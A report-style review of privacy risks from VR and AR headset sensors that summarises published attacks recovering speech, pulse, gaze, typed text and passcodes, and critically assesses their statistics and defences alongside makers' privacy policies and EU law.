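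Federated learning doesn't give bystanders a choice either. If a headset trains a speech recogniser on its own recordings, a bystander's voice becomes part of the wearer's training data. The recording stays on the wearer's headset, but *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) reports that an attacker can infer age and accent from the model updates alone.

### Speech from motion sensors

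In early 2022, Shi, Xu and colleagues, including researchers at Rutgers University, presented *Face-Mic*, an attack that used a headset's motion sensors to recover speech. Apps usually need the wearer's permission to use the microphone, but at the time of the work they didn't need it to read the motion sensors.

A headset can pick up its wearer's speech because it presses against the face. Talking contracts facial muscles, which nudge the headset, and vibrations from the vocal folds reach it through the skull. In a test to separate these two effects, a volunteer mouthed words silently. The signal above 100 hertz disappeared, leaving only the slower muscle movements. Recorded speech played at a headset on a mannequin produced only a weak signal, so sound travelling through the air contributes little.

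In the attack, an app collects motion readings in the background and sends them to the attacker. Software removes head and body movements, then separates muscle movements from bone vibrations by frequency. A neural network uses both to classify the spoken word. The researchers tested this on 45 people aged 24 to 36, using an Oculus Quest, an HTC Vive Pro and two phones in cardboard holders. Each person said 11 digits (zero to nine, plus "oh") and 20 words, ten times each.

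| What the attacker has from the victim | Quest, digits | Quest, words | Vive, digits | Vive, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion data labelled with the words spoken | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Unlabelled motion data | 54% | 48% | 44% | 39% |
| Nothing | 44% | 40% | 33% | 30% |
| Random guess | 9% | 5% | 9% | 5% |

The first row assumes an attacker who already knows what the victim said in other recordings, and the researchers divided recordings at random between training and testing. The third row is closer to what a stranger's app could do. If errors are independent, 44% accuracy per digit gives about a two-in-a-million chance (0.44¹⁶) of getting all 16 digits of a payment card right, while 99% accuracy gives an 85% chance. The test also used isolated words from a short list, which are much easier to recognize than conversation.

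The network identified the speaker more than 97% of the time among 15 people on the Quest, and 93% of the time among only 10 people on the Vive. Shi and colleagues also report over 85% accuracy in identifying gender on these headsets without labelled data from the victim. Eight of the ten Vive wearers were men, so always answering "male" would have scored 80% on that headset.

Technology Networks' *VR Headset Hacks Could Steal Sensitive Information* reports that one of the researchers, Yingying Chen, suggested adding ductile material to the foam cover and headband to absorb the vibrations. Giving apps fewer readings per second might also help, because a sensor can only capture vibrations up to half its sampling rate. The phones, which took about 200 readings a second against the headsets' 1,000, recognised a stranger's digits only 24% of the time and words 21% of the time. With labelled data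 from the victim, accuracy still exceeded 93%. Muscle movements are slow enough to be captured at the lower rate.

The same sensors may reveal vital signs as well as speech. *FaceReader* (2021) describes a way to extract vital signs from headset motion data, again without asking for permission.

### Pulse from the eye cameras

Each heartbeat sends blood into the skin, which then absorbs slightly more light. A camera can detect this change without visible light. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Contact Photoplethysmogram and Instantaneous Heart Rate Estimation from Infrared Face Video*, recovered heart rate from infrared video of seven people who sat still and faced the camera. A headset's eye-tracking cameras also use infrared light, and they move with the head, so the wearer doesn't have to sit still.

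Braun, Armani and colleagues (2025), in *egoPPG*, tried this with Project Aria glasses, a research device made by Meta. They recorded more than 13 hours of eye video from 25 people aged 19 to 32, who watched a documentary, did office and kitchen work, walked, danced and rode an exercise bike. The eye itself was a poor source because it moves and blinks, so their neural network learned to use the skin around it. The network also used the glasses' motion sensor to give less weight to frames blurred by movement.

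For people who weren't in its training data, the network's heart-rate estimates were off by an average of 7.67 beats a minute. The average error was 5.52 while they watched the video and 12.91 while they cycled. For comparison, Braun and colleagues cite errors of 3.0 at rest and 4.6 on a bike for an Apple Watch.

That is accurate enough to tell rest from exercise, since average heart rate ranged from about 71 beats a minute during the video to 113 on the bike. A small jump in response to an advertisement would be too small to distinguish from the error. The estimates correlated well with the true heart rate (0.85, where 1 is perfect), but some of that correlation comes from the difference between activities, which an observer could guess from the wearer's movements. The researchers also left out 20 of 150 recorded tasks because their reference sensor had been unreliable, for example when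 it moved. The camera-based estimates may have been less accurate during those tasks too.

Stress is harder to measure than heart rate. One common measure looks at how much the time between heartbeats varies, which tends to fall under stress. If Iₖ is the k-th interval between beats and there are N intervals, it is

RMSSD = √( Σₖ (Iₖ₊₁ − Iₖ)² / (N − 1) )

For heartbeat intervals of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.79 seconds, the differences are 0.04 and −0.05, which gives an RMSSD of about 0.045 seconds. Heart rate can be measured by counting beats over a minute, but RMSSD requires timing every beat to within hundredths of a second. Braun and colleagues used 30 frames a second, so successive frames were 0.033 seconds apart. Woelk, Garfinkel and Mayiwar compared camera methods with electrocardiograms in 77 healthy adults and found the same weakness in camera methods generally. Average heart rate was off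 by only 1.67 beats a minute, but estimates of an individual's heart-rate variability had limited accuracy.

Ordinary apps can't use the eye-camera method on headsets that withhold eye images from them, such as the Quest Pro, but the device maker's own software could. A single eye image reconstructed from a federated update wouldn't be enough to run the method, because its network takes in 128 consecutive frames, or about four seconds of video.

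### Emotion and personality from a pair of glasses

Glasses that can pick up pulse, gaze and head movement might also reveal how the wearer feels. In *egoEMOTION*, Jammot, Braun and colleagues (2025) compared such glasses with sensors attached to the body. The 43 participants were aged 19 to 29 and mostly students. They wore Project Aria glasses with a pulse sensor added to the nose pad, along with a chest belt to measure heart activity, a second belt to measure breathing, and finger electrodes to measure skin conductance.

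Each person completed 16 tasks. In nine, they watched short film clips chosen to evoke particular emotions. The others included playing Jenga, eating unpleasant jelly beans, writing to someone they had lost and playing a horror game. After each task, participants rated their arousal (how activated they felt), valence (how pleasant the feeling was) and dominance (how much in control they felt). They also divided 100% among eight emotions and "neutral", and the model had to predict which received the largest share. A questionnaire measured five personality traits.

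The table gives F1 scores in per cent for models tested on people left out of training.

| Prediction | Glasses | Body sensors | Both | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal (high or low) | 78 | 76 | 78 | 64 |
| Valence (high or low) | 76 | 69 | 77 | 55 |
| Dominance (high or low) | 68 | 66 | 68 | 57 |
| Strongest of nine emotions | 46 | 24 | 46 | 11 |
| Five personality traits (high or low) | 57 | 50 | 59 | 53 |

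The personality result is only four points better than guessing on average. With 43 people, luck alone could easily move the score for one trait by seven or eight points.

The arousal result has a different problem, in that the sensors may have added nothing. Every signal, from blinks to breathing, scored between 75 and 78 on its own. If the random guesses matched the proportions in the data, about 64% of the ratings were "high", and always answering "high" would score about 78 (2 · 0.64 / 1.64 = 0.78).

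The glasses did much better than the body sensors at predicting named emotions, and head movement alone scored 44. But the models were trained on data from other people doing all 16 tasks, so a model that recognised the task could predict the emotion most people reported for it without detecting anything about this person's feelings. The task's length was one clue, because the researchers' eye and head features included the sum of all readings over the task, which grows with time. Gravity dominates an accelerometer's readings, so unless the researchers removed it, the sum roughly measures how long the task lasted.

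Jammot and colleagues acknowledge that head movement might reveal the activity rather than the emotion. They reply that head movement predicted emotion better for the film clips, when everyone was sitting and watching, than for the activities. That rules out the simplest explanation, but a model could still be recognising the clip rather than the emotion. Testing on clips absent from training would help settle this. The distinction matters for privacy because an app can already identify the clip it is showing. The sensors would add information about how this viewer's reaction differs from everyone else's.

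### Muscle and brain signals

Meta already sells its Ray-Ban Display glasses with a wristband, the Neural Band, whose electrodes detect electrical activity in the muscles that move the fingers. This technique, electromyography, lets the wearer control the glasses with small gestures. Tremor and fatigue also alter muscle activity, so raw readings could contain health information that isn't needed to control the glasses.

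Brain sensing is still mostly a research tool. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the combined activity of very large numbers of nerve cells. OpenBCI's Galea adds EEG and other body sensors to a Varjo headset. Jammot and colleagues describe an older experiment that recorded EEG from 32 people as they watched 40 music videos and rated their feelings. Such recordings can give clues to a person's state, but they fall far short of transcribing thoughts. Some US states nevertheless have laws covering neural data.

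The Vision Pro and Galaxy XR have no listed sensors for brain activity (EEG), muscle activity or skin conductance. Cameras and motion sensors can partly replace a pulse sensor. But Jammot and colleagues say that skin conductance remains hard to estimate from video, and there is no comparable substitute for EEG.

Glasses without a heart-rate sensor can also get the data from a second device. *HeartbeatCam* (2026) describes a system that pairs augmented-reality glasses with a heart-rate watch. When the wearer's RMSSD drops well below its level over the previous week, a phone triggers the glasses' camera. The system therefore photographs whoever is in front of a stressed wearer. Makers can also build the sensor into the glasses, as Meta did with the contact heart-rate sensor in its second generation of Aria research glasses.

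### The dispute over emotion labels

Critics of emotion recognition argue that no expression or bodily reaction reliably corresponds to one feeling. People frown when they concentrate and laugh when they are embarrassed. A racing heart can result from fear, delight or climbing stairs. On this view, people who warn that headsets will read users' emotions give the industry's claims too much credit.

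The objection applies much more strongly to naming a feeling than to detecting arousal. Arousal has physical effects, such as wider pupils and a faster pulse, that sensors can measure. Naming the feeling also requires knowing what caused it. Jammot and colleagues note that fear, sadness, disgust and anger can all combine high arousal with low valence, so measuring those two can't tell them apart.

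The voice experiments fit this distinction but don't prove it. Feng and colleagues' best model for arousal reached an agreement of 0.59 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, while the best F1 for naming emotions was 42. The two scales aren't directly comparable. Listeners labeled the clips, so the models learned how speakers sounded to others, which may differ from how they felt. Self-reports like those in *egoEMOTION* measure feelings more directly, but participants gave them after each task and may have misremembered.

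The critics are probably right that a headset can't reliably tell anger from fear. But an advertiser may not need to know which emotion someone feels, because it is useful just to know that a product made their pupils widen.

Unreliable labels can also harm the people they describe. Parkinson's disease often makes the face less expressive and the voice quieter and flatter, which software trained on people without the disease could wrongly label as boredom or sadness. If an employer used such software in a virtual job interview, the applicant could be rejected for a feeling they never had. They would probably never see the score, so they couldn't dispute it. The labels for sex were 98% accurate, but they may include similar errors, since Feng and colleagues note that some people's voices don't fit the two categories. Those people probably account for much of the remaining 2%, and the same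 person may be mislabeled every time they speak.

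## Attacks demonstrated on commercial headsets

An attack on a commercial headset tests whether the maker's protections hold, because the attacker has only what an outsider could get from a real product. In most of the experiments on gaze, movement and voice, volunteers gave their data to researchers, who measured what it contained, so a headset maker can reply that no outsider would ever receive such data.

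A demonstration of an attack on a commercial headset usually covers one software version and a few people, and it doesn't show that anyone has used the attack against a real wearer.

Four recent attacks involve gaze. In the first, an app receives gaze data with the wearer's permission and uses it for another purpose. In the other three, the attacker doesn't need the gaze data.

### Permission granted for another purpose

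A social app can legitimately ask for gaze data to move an avatar's eyes. Once the wearer agrees, little stops the app from analysing the data for other purposes. *PeekXR* (Peng, Ali and Farrukh, 2025) tested whether gaze data alone could reveal what kind of video someone was watching.

Researchers recorded the gaze of people watching virtual-reality videos on a Quest Pro, 72 times a second. They used 20 videos from each of seven genres: fashion, gaming, music, news, podcasts, films and sports. They trained neural networks on gaze directions, the speed of eye movements and the length of fixations, then tested them on a fifth of the videos, which they had excluded from training. The networks identified the correct genre 75% of the time on average, compared with 14% for guessing, and did well even with four seconds of data.

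The two-page conference poster doesn't state how many people took part. The networks were tested on new videos, but they may have been trained on data from the same viewers, since the poster lists adapting the method to "arbitrary users" as future work. Identifying which app someone is using is also left for future work, though it could reveal much more than an interest in podcasts. The poster mentions adult content as an example category, but the test didn't include any.

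The scenario also requires one app to collect gaze data while the wearer uses another. Quest headsets generally don't run two standalone apps at once, so the attack would rarely be possible on the headset used to test it.

Peng and colleagues didn't test a defence. They mention adding noise to the gaze data, but this would also make it harder to select things by looking. A permission prompt doesn't help, because the wearer has already granted access. It might be better for the headset's own software to draw the avatar and give the app only the resulting video, not the gaze coordinates. Apple does this on the Vision Pro, but a different attack worked using only the avatar video.

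### Typing recovered from an avatar's eyes

The avatar on Apple's Vision Pro, called Persona, is a lifelike moving image of the wearer's face. Apps and websites with camera permission receive it as if it came from a webcam. Wearers can type by looking at each key on a floating keyboard and pinching their fingers to press it. Apple withholds gaze data from apps and lets only the operating system handle the keyboard. Typing by gaze also avoids most of the hand and head movements that earlier attacks on headset keyboards relied on. But when someone typed during a video call, everyone on the call could see their avatar's eyes move from key to key.

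In *GAZEploit*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) used recordings of people's avatars to work out what they had typed. Anyone who sees the avatar in a call or live stream can carry out the attack without installing anything on the headset. Software estimates gaze direction in each frame and looks for signs of typing. During typing, the eyes move between stops in a small area at a fairly regular pace, and blink less. In one demonstration, the wearer blinked once in 40 seconds of typing, compared with about once every seven seconds otherwise.

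The software treats each stop as a keypress. The keyboard's position in the room isn't given, but most text uses some keys near the edges, such as the space bar, so the software can get a good estimate of the keyboard's position and size from the spread of the stops. It then ranks the keys closest to each stop.

The experiment had 30 participants. In the main part, 23 people joined a Zoom call on a Vision Pro and did ordinary tasks, including signing in to a Google account, sending messages, playing a game and changing a passcode. In a second part, 15 people, eight of them from the first group, typed sentences. The software detected 96.8% of keypresses, but about 14% of the keypresses it reported hadn't happened. The table shows how often it identified individual keys in the main part.

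| Text typed | First guess correct | Correct key among five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 38.7% | 92.1% |
| Passwords | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Web and email addresses | 35.3% | 86.1% |
| Passcodes | 59.1% | 73.0% |

These figures are for single keys, but an attacker needs every character of a password. Wang and colleagues argue that having five candidates per character reduces the possibilities for a random 12-character password from 3.2 × 10²¹ to 5¹², or about 240 million, few enough for even an old computer to try them all. This assumes that the right character is always among the five. If the chance of that is 77% for each character and the errors are independent, all 12 will be among the candidates only about 4% of the time (0.77¹²). For eight characters, it's about 12%. False keypresses make the task harder, since the reported rate implies about two of them in a 12-character password.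 The attacker also needs a way to check millions of guesses, which isn't possible on a login page that blocks repeated failures.

Messages are easier to recover because a dictionary can rule out most combinations of letters. In the sentence test, the software identified 858 of 1,575 words, or 54%, in an average of 4.3 guesses. The researchers took the words in the sentences from a list of 10,000 common English words, and the software guessed from the same list, so it would do worse on names and slang. Still, half the words may be enough to tell what a private message is about.

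For six-digit passcodes, the first guess was right 8.3% of the time, and the code was among the first 32 guesses 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues overstate this result when they write that it "guarantees" that an attacker could unlock the device or get into financial apps within hours. Three-quarters of the codes weren't found in 32 guesses, and a stranger on a video call doesn't have the headset.

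The researchers reported the attack in April 2024, according to MacRumors (2024). Apple's security team reproduced it, and Apple fixed the flaw in visionOS 1.3, released on 29 July (Apple, 2024). The headset now suspends Persona while the virtual keyboard is active. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw as medium severity, with a score of 5.3 out of 10, in *CVE-2024-40865* (2024).

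The fix should work well against this attack because it removes the images the attack needs. The avatar's eyes stay visible during the rest of the call, when they may show that the wearer is reading instead of looking at the person speaking. Apple couldn't hide this without making the avatar less useful, because people expect to see where the other person is looking.

### Gaze estimated from frame timing

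An app can learn something about gaze even without receiving gaze coordinates or an avatar. Foveated rendering concentrates graphics processing on whatever the wearer is looking at. Apps can measure how long each frame takes to draw, because developers need this to keep the picture smooth. Frame timing is therefore a possible side channel, a by-product that reveals information the system was meant to withhold. *EyeSpy* cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who used processor and graphics measurements on headsets to infer which apps were running, which hand gestures people made and which virtual keys they pressed.

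In the *EyeSpy* attack, the wearer installs what seems to be an ordinary game. The game moves an invisible object that is slow to render across the wearer's view. When the object crosses the place where the wearer is looking, the headset renders it in full detail and the frame takes slightly longer. The game can then estimate the gaze from the object's position at that moment. One sweep gives the horizontal position and a second gives the vertical position.

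The researchers tested this with 15 people who explored a simple street scene on a Quest Pro for a minute, and six who looked around an even simpler one on a Varjo XR-4 for 45 seconds. With one estimate a second, the average error was 4.36 degrees horizontally and 2.88 vertically on the Quest Pro, and 3.98 and 3.24 on the Varjo. Four degrees is about 7 cm at a distance of one metre, which is accurate enough to tell which of several large advertisements someone is looking at, but not which key on a keyboard.

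The standard deviations of the individual estimates were larger than the average errors. The range of errors reported in the abstract, 1.1 to 4.4 degrees, includes tests on a desktop computer that had no eye tracker and replayed recorded gaze. The lowest errors came from those desktop tests, and neither headset had an average error below 2.88 degrees.

People turn their heads towards what they're looking at, so their eyes usually point near the middle of the view. An app that always guessed "straight ahead" might therefore do fairly well, and the published results don't include this comparison. But there's good evidence that the timing contributes something. Weakening the foveated rendering shouldn't have mattered if the estimates didn't depend on it, yet when the researchers did this for one additional participant, the horizontal error rose from 2.83 to 9.27 degrees and the vertical error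 from 2.72 to 7.60.

Wearers didn't seem to notice the attack. On a scale from 0 to 100 for whether they had seen strange objects, their average rating was 4.6 with the attack running and 0.1 without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, although a study of 15 people could easily miss a small effect.

The attack would matter most on the Vision Pro, which withholds gaze from apps but uses it for rendering. The researchers didn't test it there. They chose headsets that let them record the wearer's true gaze, which they needed to measure the attack's errors. On the Varjo, an app can request gaze data directly. On the Quest Pro, according to the paper, an app needs the wearer's consent even to use gaze-dependent rendering. The experiment therefore shows that frame timing reveals gaze on commercial headsets. It makes an attack on the Vision Pro plausible but doesn't show that Apple's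 protection fails.

The researchers also built detectors that look for unusual variation in frame timing. The best one reached an F1 of 0.99 with at least a second of data, but it only had to recognise an attack that repeats at a fixed pace. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could vary the pace to avoid detection. The scenes were simple too. In a busy game, explosions and crowds would make frame times uneven without any attack, and we don't know how many false alarms they would cause. The headset recordings also contained few stretches that were clearly free of the attack. F1 doesn't count the times a detector correctly raises no alarm, so a detector that always raised the alarm would score well on data consisting mostly of attacks.

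This leak is harder to prevent than the one through Persona, because Apple can suspend an avatar for a few seconds, but a headset uses foveated rendering all the time to keep its frame rate up. Locking the frame rate to the display would hide some of the variation, but an app could still measure the graphics processor's working time. A headset could also add misleading work of its own, which would reduce performance somewhat. The researchers suggest both defenses but tested neither. Varjo told them that the attack fell outside its security model because its customers are businesses and researchers who are expected to run only trusted software, and whose users know that the headset records their eyes. Meta didn't reply.

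### A passcode recovered from head movement

The last attack uses video of the wearer rather than data from the headset. In *GAZELEAK*, Heo, Lee and Kim (2026) filmed people from the front while they entered passcodes on a Vision Pro. Their attacker is a bystander with a phone or someone with access to a security camera, neither of whom is in any of the three positions from which people ordinarily obtain headset data.

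The attack works because people usually turn their heads slightly in the same direction as their eyes when they look from one key to another, and a camera can detect turns of less than a degree. The pinches are visible too, so the video shows when the wearer pressed each key. Software measures how the head moved between presses, estimates how far apart the two keys were, and ranks all one million six-digit codes by how well they fit these estimates.

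The three authors were the only participants. Each entered six codes, five times each, on a copy of Apple's keypad. To attack one person's codes, the researchers trained the software on labelled recordings of the other two. They then combined the target's five recordings of each code. They counted a code as recovered if it was among the software's first ten guesses, because the Vision Pro allows up to ten failed attempts.

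| Participant | Codes recovered, out of six | Median rank of the correct code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 12,786 |

The software recovered ten of the 18 codes. Luck can't explain this, since ten random guesses would find a given code only once in 100,000 tries. The overall rate was 56%, but the rates for the three participants were 100%, 67% and 0%, and a sample of three is too small to show which is typical. Even for the third participant, the correct code usually ranked far above the middle of the list (position 500,000), where it would fall on average if the video held no information about it. Such a ranking helps only an attacker who can get around the limit of ten attempts.

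A single recording is often not enough. In a separate test, where the researchers trained the software on the victim's own labelled movements, the attack still typically recovered all six of the first participant's codes from one recording, but only one of the second's and none of the third's. Someone who shares an office with the wearer could collect five recordings more easily than a stranger in a café. The camera doesn't have to be very good, since the attack still worked with the first two participants after the researchers reduced the video to 540 lines or to six frames a second.

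The participants knew the purpose of the experiment, so they might have turned their heads more than usual or tried to hold them still. The third participant also kept looking up at the code displayed above the keypad, which added movements unrelated to the keys. Heo and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the poor result. If so, someone entering a familiar code could be easier to attack.

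The method may also work better for these three people than for others. The software used 14 of 100 possible measurements of head movement. When it was trained on each person's own movements, the correct code had a median rank of 9 with these 14 measurements and 618 with 14 chosen at random. The researchers had reasons for their choice and used the same 14 for everyone, but they had no other participants to check it on. Heo and colleagues call the study preliminary and plan a larger one with participants who don't know its purpose.

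Apple could change the passcode keypad so that head movements reveal less. If the keys were smaller and closer together, people could select them with their eyes alone, but the keys would also be harder to hit. If the digits were shuffled each time, the same movement would no longer correspond to the same pair of digits. Shuffling would also make passcodes much harder to recover with Wang and colleagues' attack, which relies on the standard layout too. But people enter codes more slowly and make more mistakes when the digits aren't where they expect. Heo and colleagues reported their findings to Apple but didn't test either defence. Unlocking the headset with an iris scan reduces the number of times anyone can film the passcode being entered, although the Vision Pro still requires the passcode after a restart or a long period without use.

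### What withholding gaze data still protects

An app permission controls only one route by which gaze data leave the headset. The headset also uses gaze to animate faces, render images and select keys, and the last three attacks recover gaze from the visible or measurable effects of these functions. To keep gaze private, a maker therefore has to check every function that uses it. Apple's fix for Persona is a good example, because it interrupts one function when that function would reveal the most. No similar fix is available for foveated rendering, which has to run continuously.

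Restricting access to gaze data probably still makes people harder to recognise, even if it doesn't fully hide what they look at. An app with direct access on a Quest Pro can get 72 readings a second, whereas the *EyeSpy* attack gets one, with an error of several degrees. One reading a second can show what holds someone's attention, but it misses the shape and speed of individual saccades, which help to identify people by their eye movements. *EyeSpy* suggests that software could fill in some of the missing detail, but doesn't show that the result would identify anyone.

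Federated learning wouldn't have prevented any of these attacks, because none of them used a model update or recordings that a company had collected for training. The researchers trained their attack software on public datasets or on data from their own participants, and then needed only an app's gaze data, a video or a record of frame times.

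## What headset makers disclose and what the law requires

A headset maker sets the rules for what data app developers can get without an attack, and its privacy policy is often the only public account of what data it keeps for itself.

### What apps can request

*EyeSpy* compares the rules on four headsets. It describes the gaze data from two of them as "raw", meaning a continuous stream of gaze estimates (which this report calls abstracted data), not images of the eye.

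| Headset | Gaze data an app can receive | App needs consent for gaze-driven rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro | None, only which item the wearer selected | No |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | Coarse or fine, depending on the permission | Yes |
| Meta Quest Pro | Continuous stream | Yes |
| Varjo XR-4 | Continuous stream | No |

Apple promises in *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025) that the Vision Pro does not share eye input with apps, websites or Apple itself. But according to Apple's *Foveated Streaming*, since visionOS 26.4 an app can show content streamed from another computer, which sends a sharp picture only for the approximate region where the wearer is looking. In *Opening gaze data to streamer developers?*, a developer, WhisperTheWolf, asked Apple to let more companies build such software. An Apple engineer replied in June 2026 that visionOS 27 does so, and that it gives those companies'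 streaming extensions approximate gaze data.

The engineer said that Apple reviews each extension, that the wearer must agree at the start of every session, and that the extension runs separately from the game, which doesn't receive the gaze data. Technical restrictions are meant to keep the data inside the extension. But the computer sending the picture must receive data showing roughly where the wearer is looking to sharpen the right part. If that computer belongs to a cloud service, its operator could in principle keep a rough record of where the wearer looked.

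The Galaxy XR runs Google's Android XR, which has separate permissions for coarse eye tracking, fine eye tracking, face tracking and hand tracking. An app has to ask the wearer for each one, according to Google's *Understand permissions for XR*. Google intends the coarse mode for animating an avatar's eyes and the fine mode for more precise uses. Both modes give the position and direction of the eyes, but with different accuracy, according to Google's *XR ANDROID eye tracking*.

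This lets a wearer refuse precise tracking and still have a lifelike avatar. But an app also needs the fine permission to use foveated rendering, according to Unity's *Eye tracking and foveated rendering*. A game that tracks gaze only to save computing power must therefore request the same permission as one that studies the wearer's gaze, and the wearer can't allow one use without the other. The Vision Pro avoids this by handling foveated rendering in the operating system, although frame timing can still leak gaze.

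The rules for faces and hands are more alike. Android XR apps that request the face camera receive a video of the wearer's avatar instead, according to Android Authority's *Google confirms Android XR will give apps access to your headset's cameras* (2025). The attack on Apple's Persona showed that an avatar's eyes can also reveal a lot. Quest Pro apps can receive facial-expression scores if the wearer allows it. Apple requires permission for hand tracking, which gives an app the hands' movements and their approximate size and shape.

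At least one maker lets apps access more eye data. Magic Leap has a transparency policy for apps that send eye-tracking data off its Magic Leap 2 headset, and one of the policy's examples is an app that streams eye images to an external display. Such an app would have access to eye images, which the Quest Pro deletes and the Vision Pro keeps from apps.

### What companies keep and use for training

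Apple says the measurements it takes when a wearer sets up eye and hand control stay on the headset. The iris data used to unlock the headset also stays there, encrypted and never backed up, according to Apple's *Optic ID & Privacy*.

Meta's documents are more complicated, partly because more of its features use servers. Its eye-tracking and face-tracking software deletes camera images after analysing them, but Meta may process the resulting gaze estimates and expression scores on its servers. The "fit adjustment" feature, which checks whether the headset is sitting properly, keeps images for longer. Meta (2026) states in the UK version of its headset privacy policy that the Quest Pro stores these images of the eyes and lower face on the device.

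Crash reports are another exception because, according to the UK policy, they can include small fragments of information from any camera or microphone in use at the time. Meta promises in its separate eye-tracking notice that crash logs won't include eye images. Both statements can be true if the fragments come from other cameras, but wearers have to read both documents to see this.

To improve eye tracking, Meta collects figures such as tracking quality and how long the headset takes to find the eyes. For hand tracking, it also counts gestures. These figures reveal much less than a recording of gaze or movement. But wearers who agree to share "additional data" also send information about how they use the headset, "including eye tracking". That phrase could refer to how often they turn the feature on or to something much closer to the gaze data.

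The policy's wording on advertising is broad too. It lists the positions of the headset and controllers among the information Meta collects, and allows Meta to use the information it collects for purposes that include advertising. The US version has nearly the same wording (Meta, 2025). These passages don't promise that Meta won't choose advertisements based on how people move, though they aren't evidence that it does.

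Meta is clearest about using voice data to train models. According to Meta, its voice assistant for Quest headsets is available only in the US and Canada. Meta stores transcripts by default and uses them to improve its products, including its AI models (Meta, 2025). It stores sound recordings only if the wearer opts in, and otherwise deletes them as soon as it has processed the request. It keeps stored recordings and transcripts for up to a year. If Meta detects that the assistant started by mistake, it deletes the recording within 90 days. When a wearer asks the assistant about something they can see, Meta also stores the image and uses it for training.

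A stored transcript leaves out the voice but keeps everything the wearer said. Trained reviewers may also listen to recordings that wearers agree to store, after Meta changes the pitch. The pitch change makes a speaker harder to recognise but can't hide much of the accent, since Meta says one purpose of the review is to help its products understand regional accents.

Other voice features follow different rules. Meta deletes the recording and transcript after a wearer dictates text, and offers a version that runs entirely on the headset, according to its *Voice Dictation Privacy Notice* (2026). In Worlds, Meta's social platform, the software continually records the last few minutes of sound, video and interaction in case someone reports abuse. Meta deletes the recording if nobody does, but it can use a reported recording to train its moderation systems, so another user's report can turn a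 wearer's voice into training data.

These defaults can change after people buy the device. In April 2025, Meta told owners of its Ray-Ban glasses that it would store voice recordings from its assistant by default and that they could no longer turn this off, according to MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025). Owners could only delete recordings afterwards. The UK policy that took effect in October 2026 describes storage on the glasses as a choice again.

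### Checking practice against the policies

Researchers can check a privacy policy against the data an app actually requests or sends. For *OVRseen* (2022), Trimananda, Le and colleagues intercepted and decrypted the network traffic of 140 popular Oculus apps. They found that the apps' privacy policies didn't properly disclose about 70% of the data flows. The study predates the Quest Pro, so it can't show how apps handle gaze data.

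In a smaller study, Jarin and colleagues checked 20 popular apps on Quest and SteamVR. Quest offered more transparency and control over permissions than SteamVR. Some apps collected only the sensor data their functions needed, while others collected more or had no privacy disclosure. SteamVR is a large store for headsets connected to a PC, so a wearer's protection can vary on the same headset depending on where an app comes from.

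Policies can also be accurate but omit the most important information. In *Eye-tracking devices for virtual and augmented reality Metaverse environments*, Menéndez González and Bozkir reviewed headset policies and found most of them disappointing. Some makers, including Microsoft for the HoloLens 2 and Varjo for the XR-3, relied on a general company policy. Those with a specific policy, such as Meta and Magic Leap, discussed eye images and gaze but not what someone could infer from them.

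Outsiders can check some promises more easily than others. Anyone who can write an app can test whether a headset releases gaze data without permission. Researchers can intercept traffic to see what leaves the headset, if they can decrypt it. It is much harder to confirm that software deletes an eye image after analysing it, or that a company's server discards a gaze estimate after animating an avatar. Wearers mostly have to trust the company on these points, unless it lets independent auditors inspect its software and servers.

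### What people object to

Permission prompts rely on wearers knowing what they are agreeing to. In *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 504 people in the United States and 511 in Germany, after exclusions, about what an app could infer about them rather than about the sensor. Each person rated how comfortable they would be if an assistant app could infer 11 things about them, including stress, depression, a heart condition and sexual preference. They answered once for augmented-reality glasses and once for a phone, in random order. The researchers randomly varied who would receive the data, how long the app would store it, and whether the use sounded beneficial.

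For all 11 traits, people were more comfortable when the use would help them, making benefit the factor with the most consistent effect. But some of the less beneficial examples also changed who found out. In the heart-condition question, the app advised the wearer to see a doctor in the helpful version but told their insurer and employer in the other. The effect therefore combines the benefit to the wearer with the harm from disclosure.

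People were less comfortable when friends, colleagues, company employees or the public could see the data. They were about as comfortable with glasses as with phones. Storing data for a month instead of a day made no significant difference, but storing it indefinitely made people less comfortable about five of the traits.

Germans were more concerned than Americans about eight traits. For two of these, activity and stress, the difference disappeared when the researchers considered country alone, probably because of age. Older people were more concerned about both traits, and the Americans surveyed were 44 on average while the Germans were 30, which would have hidden a national difference. The German sample wasn't representative of the country, so the results may not hold for Germans in general.

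Bozkir and colleagues suggest federated learning as a remedy, because survey respondents were relatively comfortable with data that stayed on the device. The survey supports this less than it seems to, since for ten of the 11 traits, respondents were not significantly more comfortable with the device than with the app's cloud. The "device" version of the question also didn't mention sharing, but it didn't promise that the data would stay there. Respondents clearly disliked other people seeing their data, which a company could address by restricting its employees' access, with or without federated learning.

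### When European law treats the data as sensitive

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. This includes gaze or movement data linked to a user account. Data without a name can also be covered, since the EU's highest court has held that an internet address can be personal data if the company holding it has legal means of finding out whose it is.

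Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or its own "legitimate interests", to use any personal data. The rule is stricter for special categories, which include health data and biometric data used to identify someone. Companies can't use these unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one. For a headset maker, the usual exception would be the wearer's explicit consent.

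The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that come from technical processing of information about someone's body or behaviour and can uniquely identify them. An iris scan used to unlock a headset and a voiceprint used to log in are clear examples. An ordinary voice recording isn't biometric data just because software could turn it into a voiceprint.

Gaze is harder to classify. FPF's *Understanding Extended Reality Technology & Data Flows* notes that companies may process eye data for purposes other than identifying someone, such as fixing bugs, and that the stricter rule might not apply then. Menéndez González and Bozkir argue that it should apply whenever the data make it possible to confirm who someone is. Given the re-identification experiments, their reading would cover many gaze recordings. FPF's doubt fits the rule's wording better, because the rule refers to biometric data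 processed "for the purpose of" identifying someone.

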